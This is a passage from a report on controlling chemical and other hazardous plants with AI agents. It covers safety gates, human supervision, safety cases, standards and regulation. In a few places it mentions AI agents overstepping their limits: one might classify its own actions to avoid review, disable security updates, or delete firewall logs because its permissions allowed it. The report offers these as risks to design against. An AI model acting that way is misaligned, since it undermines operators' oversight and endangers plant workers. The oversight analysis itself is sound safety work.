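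In one operating condition, a 20% increase in feed disturbed the column's purity. In six of ten runs without the gate, the agent treated the disturbed purity as its new target and drifted further and further from the specification. The gate cut the accumulated error from 11.5 to 0.77 in the worst run and from 6.4 to 0.49 in the median run. Adding one clarifying instruction to the prompt also kept the agent from drifting in all ten runs, so better instructions may prevent errors that a safeguard would otherwise have to limit.

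Without the gate, the agent's error was about a third of the predictive controller's when the column started far from its targets, but about ten times the controller's when the task was to hold the column steady against disturbances. Rosenthal recommends conventional control for holding the column steady, however good the gate is.

For nuclear reactors, *GURU* (2026) proposes a gate that would discard any action predicted to break a hard limit, apply conventional protection and alert a human supervisor. The gate is still a research target and has no measured results. The proposal sensibly separates the learned controller's performance from the whole system's ability to stay within its limits.

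### Objections to relying on limits

The limits may be wrong, or become wrong as equipment ages. Suppose deposits reduce the example reactor's maximum cooling by a quarter. With a two-minute delay, the highest safe temperature for the switch falls from 99°C to about 96°C, so a monitor still set at 98°C would act too late. Alshiekh and colleagues' proof likewise holds only if the real plant behaves as their model allows. Owners can leave a margin, test the backup regularly and recalculate the limits whenever equipment changes. They can also track signs of ageing, such as how far the cooling valve must open to hold the usual temperature.

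If the monitor shares a sensor with the agent, one false reading can mislead both. Owners can give the monitor its own sensor, preferably one that works on a different principle, and use software to check readings against each other. *BALLAST* (2026), a system that repeatedly reconfigures a plant's network to confuse attackers, tests its own digital twin before relying on it. One test is a mass balance, the comparison of flows and level that could have exposed the false reading at Texas City. It can reveal a problem even when the twin and the sensors agree.

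Harm can also come from a sequence of steps that are each permitted. In Rosenthal's experiment, the gate allowed the agent's early moves away from the specification because each looked safe for the next 30 minutes. By the time the gate intervened, the last accepted target had also drifted, so the gate stopped purity from falling further but did not restore it. One remedy is to limit the total change from a reference fixed by engineers, instead of the change from the previous step. Limits based on the state of the plant also help. The tank filter would hold the level below 5 metres whether the agent raised the inflow in one step or in a hundred.

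Shutting down a plant is hazardous, so a safeguard that does so at every doubtful action could increase the danger. A better design responds in stages. It might first reject the action, then return control to the conventional controller, then reduce production, and shut the plant down only if the danger continues. Each stage has to begin early enough for the next one to still work. Engineers also need to decide in advance what happens if there is no earlier action to fall back on. In 51 of Rosenthal's runs, the gate blocked the agent's first proposal and the run ended because there was no previously accepted target to use instead.

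Strict limits may take away the benefit that justified using an agent. *Verifiably Safe Decentralized Control via Event-Triggered Topology Switching* (2026) simulated four tanks whose levels could each vary by 2 metres either way. Its method could certify only a four-dimensional ball inside that range, which works out to about 31% of the range's volume. All four levels could be 1.5 metres too high without breaking a limit, but the proof would not cover that state. Backup-based filters can also be too strict. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) notes that they evaluate an agent's plan by what would happen if the backup took over, so they may block a plan that would have worked.

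*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) found that, on simulated tasks such as balancing a pole, methods that limited violations only on average often scored higher than strict ones but sometimes broke the safety limits.

Some of the lost benefit comes from poor design and can be recovered. In Rosenthal's main test, the gate intervened 590 times, 534 of them because the purity target lay exactly on one of the gate's limits, so the slightest overshoot counted as a violation. Moving the target slightly inside the limit should prevent most of these interventions. A faster backup or a more accurate model could also enlarge the region where the agent may act. If the agent still saves too little to pay for its safeguards, the owner has a good reason to keep the conventional controller.

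## Can human operators supervise an AI agent?

Fixed limits prevent only the dangers engineers anticipated, so companies also rely on people to supervise an agent. Companies rarely specify what those people will do. An operator might approve each action, watch the agent and step in when something looks wrong, or only set its goals and limits.

| What the person does | What the person must know | Time available | Can the person realistically refuse? |
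|---|---|---|---|
| Approves each action | The state of the plant, the reason for the change and what will happen without it | Until the plant can no longer stay as it is | Usually in steady running, but a fault may demand a better plan |
| Watches and can intervene | What the agent should be doing, and how to run the process by hand | From the first sign of trouble until recovery is impossible | Only with enough time and recent practice |
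| Sets goals and limits | How the plant behaves in every condition the limits must cover | Days or weeks, before the agent acts | Yes, by withholding a permission, but not for single actions |

If an operator must approve each action, the agent can do nothing without a person's consent. Refusing a proposal has little consequence during steady operation, but during a fault the operator may have only minutes to think of something better. The operator may then approve the agent's proposal for lack of an alternative.

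Intervening is hardest when the process moves quickly. If the agent wrongly left the cooling valve where it was in the example reactor with a two-minute cooling delay, an operator who first noticed the problem at 90°C would have less than seven minutes to realise the agent was wrong, decide what to do and take over. After that, the temperature would pass 99°C and even full cooling could not stop it rising.

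Engineers who set an agent's limits in advance can consult colleagues, use a simulator and work without a deadline, but they are not there to judge each action as the agent takes it.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The difficulty predates AI agents. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating a process can make the operator's job harder. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they don't know how to automate. They also expect the operator to take over when the automation fails, even though the operator no longer gets the everyday practice that would prepare them for it.

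Manual skill fades with disuse. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level in a few steps, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. An operator who has only watched screens for years may have become inexperienced again. When that operator has to take over, the plant is probably behaving abnormally, so the job requires more skill than usual.

Operators' knowledge of the plant fades too, because people remember best what they use often. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. An agent that handled faults as well as routine adjustments would take away much of the practice operators still get.

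An operator who takes over also needs to know what the process has been doing. According to Bainbridge, manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for it, but the reactor example allows less than seven minutes.

Watching for rare problems is also hard. Bainbridge concluded from experiments on attention that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Requiring operators to log readings doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic controllers can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, as the cooling valve does in a fouled reactor.

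Even an attentive operator may be unable to judge an AI agent's decisions. Owners install automation because it decides faster or better than a person, then ask a person to check that it is right. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task". If people must check the details, the computer has to decide by methods and at a pace they can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. The Yokkaichi controller is useful because it can move two valves at once, which operators there cannot do, but this also makes it hard for them to check.

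Almost 30 years later, *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) used case studies from three fields to identify where these problems persisted. Language-model agents change the argument somewhat because they can explain a proposal in words. That helps only if the operator has time to check the explanation, which may be fluent but wrong.

### Alarm overload at Milford Haven

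In an emergency, an operator may have too much information. On July 24, 1994, an explosion and fires struck Texaco's Milford Haven refinery. By a widely quoted count, two operators faced 275 alarms in the eleven minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds.

Under common industry guidance, an operator should receive about one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation, and more than ten in ten minutes counts as a flood. If the two operators at Milford Haven had split the alarms evenly, each would have had about 125 in ten minutes.

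According to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. Their screens gave no proper overview of the process, and the control system showed a valve as open when it was shut. Staff also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

Operators have to divide their attention between alarms and an agent's requests for approval. An agent that proposed 100 changes a day would make about 0.7 requests every ten minutes, which is close to the guideline for alarms even before counting any alarms. If it proposed more changes during an upset, its requests would arrive during a flood of alarms.

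### Experiments in a simulated formaldehyde plant

Researchers in Dublin, Turin and elsewhere have tested whether AI can help operators through such situations. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, recruited 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, to run a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. They divided them into four equal groups, each with more help than the one before:

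- The first group had no system for prioritising alarms.
- The second had prioritised alarms.
- The third also had its procedures on screen instead of on paper.
- The fourth also had an AI that detected faults early, described their possible consequences and recommended steps to recover.

The AI combined a probabilistic model, based on equations for the process, with reinforcement learning that suggested exact settings. It was not a language model. Participants decided whether to follow its advice, which put it on the second rung of the ladder of authority.

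The table compares the fourth group with the third, using the 42 people in those groups whose results the researchers analysed.

| Simulated fault | Statistically significant effects of adding the AI |
|---|---|
| Tank pressure control fails | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms |
| Main nitrogen supply fails and the backup starts slowly | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms, more accurate settings, less serious consequences |
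| Reactor cooling fails, with a flood of alarms | Participants acknowledged more alarms |

In the researchers' earlier analysis, people with the AI took an average of 107 seconds to switch to manual control after the pressure fault, compared with 276 seconds for those without it. But the share of people who failed to bring the plant under control was not significantly lower with the AI in any of the three scenarios.

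The AI also helped least during the flood of alarms, when operators most needed help. Bainbridge cites cockpit-simulator research suggesting that assistance is instead most useful under a heavy workload. One possible reason for the difference is that the AI's model of the process was less complete in the cooling scenario.

Amazu and colleagues found that the second group, which had prioritised alarms, had fewer failures during the flood than the first. That would make a simple improvement more useful than AI in the hardest scenario, but the evidence is weak. The researchers ran about 100 statistical comparisons, so about five would appear significant by chance even if none of the changes had any effect.

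The effects on workload and attention are less clear. *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025), a study of 41 of the participants, found that people with the AI had smaller pupils during critical alarms, a sign of lower mental effort. Pulse, skin temperature and the skin's electrical response did not differ significantly. Lower effort is welcome if the AI has removed needless work, but it could also mean that people are thinking less about the plant.

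Eye tracking gives some reason for concern. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) found that during critical alarms, people with the AI looked more at its suggestions than at the written procedure. They also had lower situation awareness, meaning a poorer grasp of what the plant was doing and what it would do next. But the paper contradicts itself. Its summary reports that awareness increased, and it describes overall performance as worse with the AI in one place and better in another.

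Looking mainly at the AI's advice may lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer instead of checking it. The experiment could not measure how often people would accept bad advice, because the researchers treated the AI's suggested settings as the best available. A plant owner who wants operators to catch an agent's mistakes needs a test in which some of the advice is dangerous.

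Checking everything can also hurt performance. Bainbridge describes an experiment in which operators did worse overall with computer assistance, because they still made every decision themselves and checking the computer added to their work. At the formaldehyde plant, one participant who compared the AI's advice with the procedures recovered more slowly and had more alarms than one who relied on the AI. A comparison of two people is weak evidence, but checking could plausibly slow recovery.

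Students may also behave differently from experienced operators. The NRC ran three control-room experiments with novices, then tested the findings on formerly licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator. The formaldehyde studies need a similar follow-up.

### Assistants built on language models

Research on language-model assistants is less directly relevant to control rooms. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compared a language-model chatbot with a conventional dashboard for manufacturing decisions, and its title summarizes its conclusion about the chatbot. The main study enrolled 234 people, all with suitable industry roles and decision responsibilities. *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026), a smaller exploratory study, had each participant use both tools and rate their mental workload after every task. The tasks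 in both studies involved running a factory, not stopping a dangerous fault.

Companies have introduced control-room assistants without waiting for such research. Honeywell released its Experion Operations Assistant after pilots with Chevron and TotalEnergies. According to IoT M2M Council's *Honeywell launches AI control room assistant*, the assistant predicted alarm incidents five to ten minutes ahead on average. An operator who takes three minutes to check a warning would use 30% to 60% of that time.

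Supervision is even harder with several agents. *Turn-Taking and Coordination in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems for Real-Time Applications* (Hildebrandt, 2026) considers operators and agents that share message channels while alarms and plant conditions keep changing. An operator in such a channel could easily approve a proposal that a newer reading had already shown to be unsafe.

Misra and colleagues acknowledge that their rules for judging an agent's advice do not show how people will respond to it. Alarm fatigue, automation bias and loss of trust still need to be studied with operators. One useful experiment would vary how much operators take part in an agent's planning and in carrying out the plan. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) did this with a language-model agent used as an everyday assistant.

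### Fifty approvals a shift

Whether an operator can approve every action depends partly on how many actions the agent proposes and how long each one takes to review. A proper review might take three minutes, during which the operator reads the agent's reason for the change, checks a few instruments and considers what the change will do. If the agent proposes 100 changes a day, reviewing them all would take five hours.

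The reviews take five hours a day. With two 12-hour shifts and one operator on each, each operator spends two and a half hours reviewing 50 changes. The operator can manage this only if other duties and breaks take no more than nine and a half hours.

The table shows what happens when reviews take longer. It assumes that a proper review catches 9 in 10 unsafe changes, that the operator approves the remaining changes without looking, and that unsafe changes are equally common among reviewed and unreviewed changes.

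| Other duties and breaks | Time left for reviews | Changes properly reviewed | Unsafe changes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 hours | 150 minutes | 50 of 50 | 10% |
| 10 hours | 120 minutes | 40 of 50 | 28% |
| 11 hours | 60 minutes | 20 of 50 | 64% |
| 11.5 hours | 30 minutes | 10 of 50 | 82% |

The earlier estimate of 1.8 explosions per 100,000 years assumed that operators miss 1 in 10 unsafe changes. Operators with 11 hours of other work would miss more than six times as many, and explosions would be more than six times as frequent. By BP's own estimate, the operator at Texas City had an hour and a half to spare in steady running, which would already have been too little.

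The review workload can also rise well above the average during an upset. If the agent proposes 20 changes in half an hour, the operator needs an hour to review them, even while doing nothing else. The last approval would come about half an hour after the agent proposed the change, and the plant might be in a different state by then.

Even an operator with plenty of time gets little practice at rejecting dangerous proposals, because they are rare. In the same estimate, a potentially explosive decision gets past the validator only about once every 27 years. An operator who works a quarter of the shifts would see one about every 110 years, after approving roughly a million other changes. A better validator would reduce that practice further.

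If operators regularly accept an agent's proposed changes faster than they could read the relevant instruments, their approval has become a formality. A plant can check for this in its logs. A high acceptance rate is weaker evidence, because operators should accept nearly everything a good agent proposes.

Software might also detect when an operator is losing control of a situation. Abbas and colleagues trained a model to predict, from control-system logs, which participants would fail the alarm-flood scenario, and reported 95.8% accuracy. They propose that AI could then take over the recovery once the operator confirms. But an operator too overloaded to manage the recovery probably couldn't check the AI's plan either. It would be safer to agree beforehand, without time pressure, which actions the software may take.

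### Making supervision work

The simplest remedy is to ask for approval less often. If only 5 of the 100 daily changes need it, reviewing them properly takes 15 minutes a day. Engineers should decide which changes need approval, since an agent that classified its own actions could avoid review. The arithmetic is the main reason to make fewer requests, and the experiment on prioritised alarms provides some support.

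Each request should give reasons that the operator can check against instruments. For example, a request to cut the feed by 10% could explain that the cooling valve is fully open and the reactor has warmed by 3°C in ten minutes. The operator can confirm both on the screen, preferably using a sensor that the agent does not use. "Reduce feed to improve stability" gives the operator nothing to check. In the formaldehyde experiment, people who found the AI easier to understand also tended to have better situation awareness. This correlation does not show that better explanations would help people catch errors.

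Operators also need to keep practising running the process themselves. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where manual control is impractical. Simulators cannot reproduce unknown faults, so the training should teach general problem-solving as well as set responses. Evidence from nuclear plants supports the emphasis on training. In *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026) analysed 212 event reports and identified training quality and stress as the main influences on loss of situation awareness. Their data do not show how many hours of manual practice an operator needs.

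Drills with planted errors can test whether operators catch bad proposals. An operator would have to catch about 30 planted errors in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that they miss no more than 1 in 10. At one planted error a week, that would take more than half a year.

Bainbridge opposed making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting it. Running the drills on a simulator, and telling operators that the proposals there may contain deliberate errors, should reduce this loss of trust. The warning would also make operators more alert than usual, so they would probably perform better in the drills than in normal work. None of the control-room experiments discussed here tested such drills.

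An operator must also be free to stop the agent, or the process, without being punished for lost production. At Milford Haven, staff kept a unit running when they should have shut it down. At Yokkaichi, operators phoned to ask whether they could stop the AI, which suggests that having a switch did not by itself make them comfortable using it. Managers can make the authority explicit, have operators practise using it, and leave unnecessary stops out of performance reviews. The evidence for this comes from accidents and experience, not controlled trials. A stop must also leave the process in a safe state, for example by returning it to conventional control.

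Some failures develop within seconds, which leaves too little time for any of this. Bainbridge argued that such failures need a reliable automatic response, and that the owner should not build the process if that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

### Who gets the blame?

Some critics think a human in the loop can protect the company more than the plant. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares people in this position to the crumple zone of a car, because they absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. After an explosion, the log might record that an operator approved the fatal change at 3:12 a.m., but not that the operator had 36 seconds to review it or that a manager had chosen to send 50 requests to a person with 11 and a half hours of other work.

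Bainbridge also argued that people would remain in automated plants because the public would not accept high-risk systems without them. A company might then be tempted to keep an operator for reassurance, even if the operator could do little. An official requirement for human oversight could have the same result if it demanded a person's signature without ensuring that the person had the time and knowledge to refuse.

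The criticism doesn't apply to every operator. People can notice information that doesn't reach the agent, such as a smell, a noise or a contradictory phone call, and Bainbridge considered them impressive problem solvers when they had time. The owner can find out whether an approval step adds safety by measuring review times and running drills. If operators cannot catch planted errors under a normal workload, the risk analysis should not count their approval as a layer of protection, and the people who designed the arrangement should be responsible for a bad change.

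## What proof of safety do standards and regulators ask for?

A plant owner who has limited an agent's authority and has people supervise it must still convince others, including regulators, that the plant is safe. Companies in many hazardous industries do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

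The writer of a safety case starts with a main claim, breaks it into claims small enough to support with evidence, and explains why the evidence is relevant. The writer should also look for "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false or unsupported. This step is easy to neglect when the writer already believes the system is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found that the people who prepared the safety case had already assumed the aircraft was safe.

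### A case for one steam controller

Suppose an agent adjusts the steam that heats a distillation column. It may set the flow anywhere from 9 to 10 tonnes an hour and change it by at most 1% an hour. A separate trip cuts off the steam if the pressure gets too high. The main claim is that the column is no more likely to release flammable vapour with the agent than with its present controller.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
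|---|---|---|
| The agent can change only the steam setpoint, within its limits | Tests of the clamps and a review of network permissions | The agent can reach the valve another way, such as through an engineer's login |
| Every permitted steam rate is safe | Heat calculations, and trials at different feed rates | The trials left out a condition such as weak cooling at the top of the column |
| The column will not need its trip more often than it does now | A six-month trial in which it never needed the trip | The trial was too short, or a later version of the agent behaves differently |
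| The trip cuts off the steam in time | Regular tests of its sensor, logic and valve | The trip and the agent use the same pressure sensor |

The weakest claim is that the column will not need its trip more often with the agent running it. If it now needs the trip about once in ten years, the owner would have to run the agent for about 30 years without a trip to be 95% confident that the rate was no higher. Six months without a trip would rule out only rates above about six a year. A higher rate matters because trips sometimes fail. If the trip fails 5 times in 1,000, it would let an overpressure through about once in 2,000 years at the present rate, but about once in 33 years at six a year.

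The owner can avoid relying on this claim by assuming that the agent always picks the worst steam rate it is allowed. The case then depends on whether every permitted rate is safe, which engineers can calculate and test. They may find that some rates are unsafe. For example, a condenser that can handle the vapour from 11 tonnes of steam an hour in winter might manage only 9.5 in a heatwave. The owner would then have to lower the agent's upper limit or link it to the available cooling.

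This approach works because the agent can adjust only one setting. Nobody could list the worst actions of a language-model agent that edits repair orders, data sheets and procedures, so its safety case would have to rely more on how well it behaves.

### Methods from York and DNV

Researchers at the University of York have published two methods for building such cases. Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), from 2021, deals with a single learned component. Developers of a learned steam controller would go through six stages:

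1. Define the controller's role in the plant and the hazards it could contribute to.
2. Turn the plant's safety needs into requirements for the controller, such as never raising the steam rate when the column's pressure is above a stated value.
3. Show that the training and test data cover the conditions that matter, including rare ones.
4. Train the model and justify its design.
5. Verify the model against the requirements, using data kept apart from its development.
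6. Install it and check that it still meets the requirements with the plant's real sensors and delays.

AMLAS mainly suits models trained on a fixed dataset. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts the AMLAS stages to controllers that learn by trial and reward, using a wheeled vehicle as its example.

The other York method, Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE), from 2022, covers the whole system around the learned component. Its eight stages include defining the operating conditions, finding hazardous scenarios and deciding what the system should do when it leaves the conditions it was designed for. For the steam agent, a start-up would fall outside those conditions, so the safety case would have to show that the agent or something else recognises the start-up and that the conventional controller can take over smoothly.

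A plant owner could apply much of SACE to a language-model agent, because the owner controls the agent's limits and backup. AMLAS fits less well, because the owner would have almost no evidence for its data stage. The owner did not choose the model's training data and usually cannot inspect it, and the developer did not train the model to meet requirements about steam.

DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and energy equipment, published a recommended practice called *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* in 2023. It also uses claims and evidence, which must cover the complete system and be updated as the AI and its surroundings change. The practice is voluntary unless a contract or a regulator requires it. A buyer and a supplier can use it to agree on what they must prove, but it cannot provide the missing evidence about a particular agent.

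### What functional safety standards assume

IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 rely on disciplined development to keep faults out of software. Developers write down what the software must do, then design, program and test it. They link each requirement to the code that fulfils it and the test that checks it, so an assessor can follow the links.

A learned model's behaviour comes from a large set of numbers that nobody wrote individually, so no line of code corresponds to a requirement such as "close the steam valve at 8 bar". Some standard measures of testing also become uninformative. Engineers often check what share of a program's code their tests have run, but a single input can run nearly all of a neural network's code while testing only one case.

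The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI for fault correction in software at SIL 2 and above. A developer may justify an exception to the assessor, and the entry predates today's language models. Still, it leaves anyone who wants to put a learned model inside a safety function with a lot to justify.

Keeping the AI in the ordinary control system is much easier, but the owner can then claim little credit for safeguards there. IEC 61511 allows less than a tenfold reduction in risk for each layer and limits how many layers the owner can count. If a failure of the control system could start the accident, the owner may claim at most one protective layer within that system, and it must be independent of the failed part. Suppose an agent's clamp, validator and monitor all run in the control system and each stops 9 in 10 dangerous actions. Multiplying their effects would give a thousandfold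 reduction in risk, but the owner could claim no more than a tenfold one unless it built those safeguards to the safety standard.

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), was the international standards bodies' first attempt to connect AI with this framework. It distinguishes AI that performs a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. The steam agent and its trip are an example of the second.

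The report also groups AI technologies by how well engineers can justify them:

- Class I technology can be developed and reviewed under existing functional safety standards.
- Class II technology does not fully fit those standards, but engineers can identify other methods that give enough confidence.
- Class III technology has no known set of methods that would be enough.

A small neural network with a few inputs might reach Class II, but a general language model making safety decisions would probably be in Class III. The report describes methods and risk factors but sets no requirements, so a company cannot claim to comply with it as it can with IEC 61511.

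Its successor, TS 22440, is meant to add requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN, describes a first part that covers the same three uses of AI and works alongside existing functional safety standards. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* contains the examples and was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on April 11, 2026. No part appears to have been published since, so a plant owner cannot yet cite TS 22440 as an agreed standard.

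### Advice on AI in operational technology

Government cyber agencies have moved faster than the standards bodies. The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners has four principles: understand AI, decide whether the plant needs it, set up governance, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely. BP and other companies contributed to the guidance.

The agencies want owners to first consider whether an established technology would do the job. Their example is a hypothetical AI that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. Before buying it, the owner sets targets, including 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, and requires false alarms to be rare. The owner tests it first on separate equipment, then on more realistic systems that include real hardware, and only then in the live plant.

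The document's strongest warning is that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions, because they tend to invent plausible but false information. The agencies also advise owners to limit AI's active control without a human in the loop, partly because the AI's response can be delayed. They say owners should decide in advance how poorly the AI must perform before the plant reverts to conventional control, and should add the AI's possible failures to their existing safety procedures.

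The agencies do not define a "safety decision", and it can be hard to tell which decisions count. Keeping the outlet valve shut at Texas City looked like a production decision, but it helped cause the explosion. An owner who applies the advice only to trips and alarms would still allow an agent to make the same mistake.

The agencies acknowledge that most international AI standards are designed for office computing and that AI may not meet the safety certification plants require. They also say it is unclear whether tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for operational technology. They state that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety. The guidance is voluntary.

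### Advice on AI agents

In May, six agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It deals mainly with language-model agents in office computing but is also meant for operators of critical infrastructure. It refers them to the December guidance for governance in operational technology.

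The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad access to critical systems. They warn that an agent told to maximise a computer system's uptime might disable security updates to avoid restarts. In another example, an agent has permission to install software updates on every device. While it is installing them, a user without special privileges asks it to tidy the firewall logs, and it deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to.

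Several recommendations apply directly to a plant:

- System designers or operators decide which actions need human approval, not the agent.
- A person approves any high-impact action before the agent takes it.
- The agent cannot write to its own logs or change its own privileges.
- The agent stops and calls a person when it is uncertain.
- Owners extend the agent's access gradually and withdraw it after failures.

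The agencies also suggest having several agents approve actions of moderate risk and check one another's outputs. This advice is weaker because agents built on similar models may share the same mistakes, so a plant should not treat agreement between them as an independent safeguard.

The agencies also recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Engineers list each control action, rather than each part that could break, and ask when it would be dangerous to take the action, omit it, take it too early or late, or continue it for too long or stop too soon. For the steam agent, they would ask what happens if it raises the steam rate when cooling is weak, or fails to lower it when the feed stops. The method is useful for agents because it can find dangerous actions even when every component works as designed, though it does not show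 how likely those actions are.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners consider current methods for evaluating agents immature. Small changes in wording can alter the results, and tests only partly capture real conditions. Until these methods improve, they advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to prioritise resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency. In August, after an incident involving an agent, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated its advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks and keep a human in the loop.

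Reversibility is a hard test to meet in a chemical plant. An owner can restore yesterday's steam setpoint, but not a reactor's contents once they have started to decompose. Closed-loop control by a language-model agent could fit this advice only where limits on the agent made every permitted action low-risk.

### Major-hazard law

Laws on hazardous plants predate language-model agents but apply to whatever runs the plant. They differ mainly in who must prove what.

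In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's process safety management rule covers sites that hold dangerous chemicals above set quantities, such as 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) of flammable liquid or gas in one process. The employer must analyse the hazards, review that analysis at least every five years, keep safety equipment in working order, train operators and document that its equipment follows recognised good engineering practice. An agent that can change a setpoint belongs in the hazard analysis, and installing it would normally require management of change. The rule does not require a safety case, so a US owner may never have to set out a complete argument that the agent is safe.

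The EU's Seveso III Directive puts the burden of proof on operators more explicitly. Those with large quantities of dangerous substances on site must take all measures necessary to prevent major accidents and be able to prove to the authorities that they have. Operators of sites with the largest quantities must also submit a safety report showing that they have identified the major hazards and made the plant's design and operation safe and reliable enough. They must review the report at least every five years and before any modification that could significantly affect major-accident hazards.

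Britain applies similar duties through the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) Regulations 2015. Its regulators judge whether an operator has taken "all measures necessary" by whether it has reduced the risk to as low as reasonably practicable. A COMAH safety report is therefore a natural place for the argument that an agent is safe. But none of these laws specifies how much evidence an assessor needs to accept a claim about a language model.

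### Does the EU AI Act reach a chemical plant?

The EU AI Act probably does not classify an agent that adjusts a chemical plant through the plant's own control system as high-risk. The Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk AI, including risk management, data governance, technical documentation and human oversight. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed these duties and clarified which systems they apply to. It took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

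The table shows the routes that matter most for industrial control. Its first two dates come from Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

| Route | What it covers | When the duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components used to run critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity | December 2, 2027 |
| Regulated products | Safety components of products such as pressure equipment, if the product needs assessment by a third party | August 2, 2028 |
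| Machinery | Safety components of machinery, through machinery law | August 2, 2028 |

Chemical production and oil refining are not on the infrastructure list. For listed services, the Commission's draft guidelines treat an AI as high-risk only if the company using it is a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU law, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026). The same AI could therefore be high-risk at one power company and not at another.

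Under the guidelines, AI must also protect the infrastructure directly to count as high-risk. In its examples, the European Commission treats an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network as high-risk. A tool that predicts maintenance on a gas pipeline is not high-risk if the existing safety systems remain independent of it. The electricity examples are harder to reconcile with each other. Software that detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdowns is high-risk, but very similar software is not if an operator checks the anomalies it finds.

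The product route could reach some equipment inside a chemical plant. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) includes the laws on pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres among the laws that count. So a supplier might have to comply if it sells a pressure vessel with built-in AI that can shut the vessel down. But the EU's pressure equipment law excludes equipment that a user assembles on site under its own responsibility, as in many industrial installations. An agent that sends setpoints across such a plant is hard to describe as a component of any one regulated product.

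Where the product route does apply, it can cover AI described as an optimiser. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, AI whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component, while AI used solely for non-safety aspects of optimisation or automation is not. The Commission's draft gives the example of software that improves combustion in a household gas appliance. Saving fuel is not a safety function, but the software is a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. The draft counts drift, late responses and wrong outputs as malfunctions.

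That test could also change which systems count as high-risk under the infrastructure route. The draft guidelines, published in May before the Omnibus was final, suggest that a steam optimiser in a power station is not high-risk because it doesn't directly protect anything. But its failure might endanger people, which the final text treats as enough to make it a safety component.

The Omnibus moved machinery, which includes pumps and compressors, to a part of the Act where the high-risk technical duties do not apply directly, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. Similar requirements will be added to machinery law instead and must apply from August 2, 2028, according to a government memorandum published by the Northern Ireland Assembly.

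The law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* reports that the draft also covers linked agents that coordinate their actions for a high-risk purpose. A company therefore could not avoid the rules just by splitting a safety task among several agents. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026).

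McCann FitzGerald notes that infrastructure systems in use before December 2, 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those used by public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. This gives companies a reason to install AI before the deadline. They will also need to know whether replacing an agent's language model counts as a significant design change.

### Safety, offshore and nuclear regulators

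Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) said in 2024 that existing health and safety law covers AI. A company whose use of AI affects safety must therefore assess the risks, including cyberattacks, and reduce them so far as is reasonably practicable. It must do this without waiting for an AI law, but it does not need special permission to use an agent.

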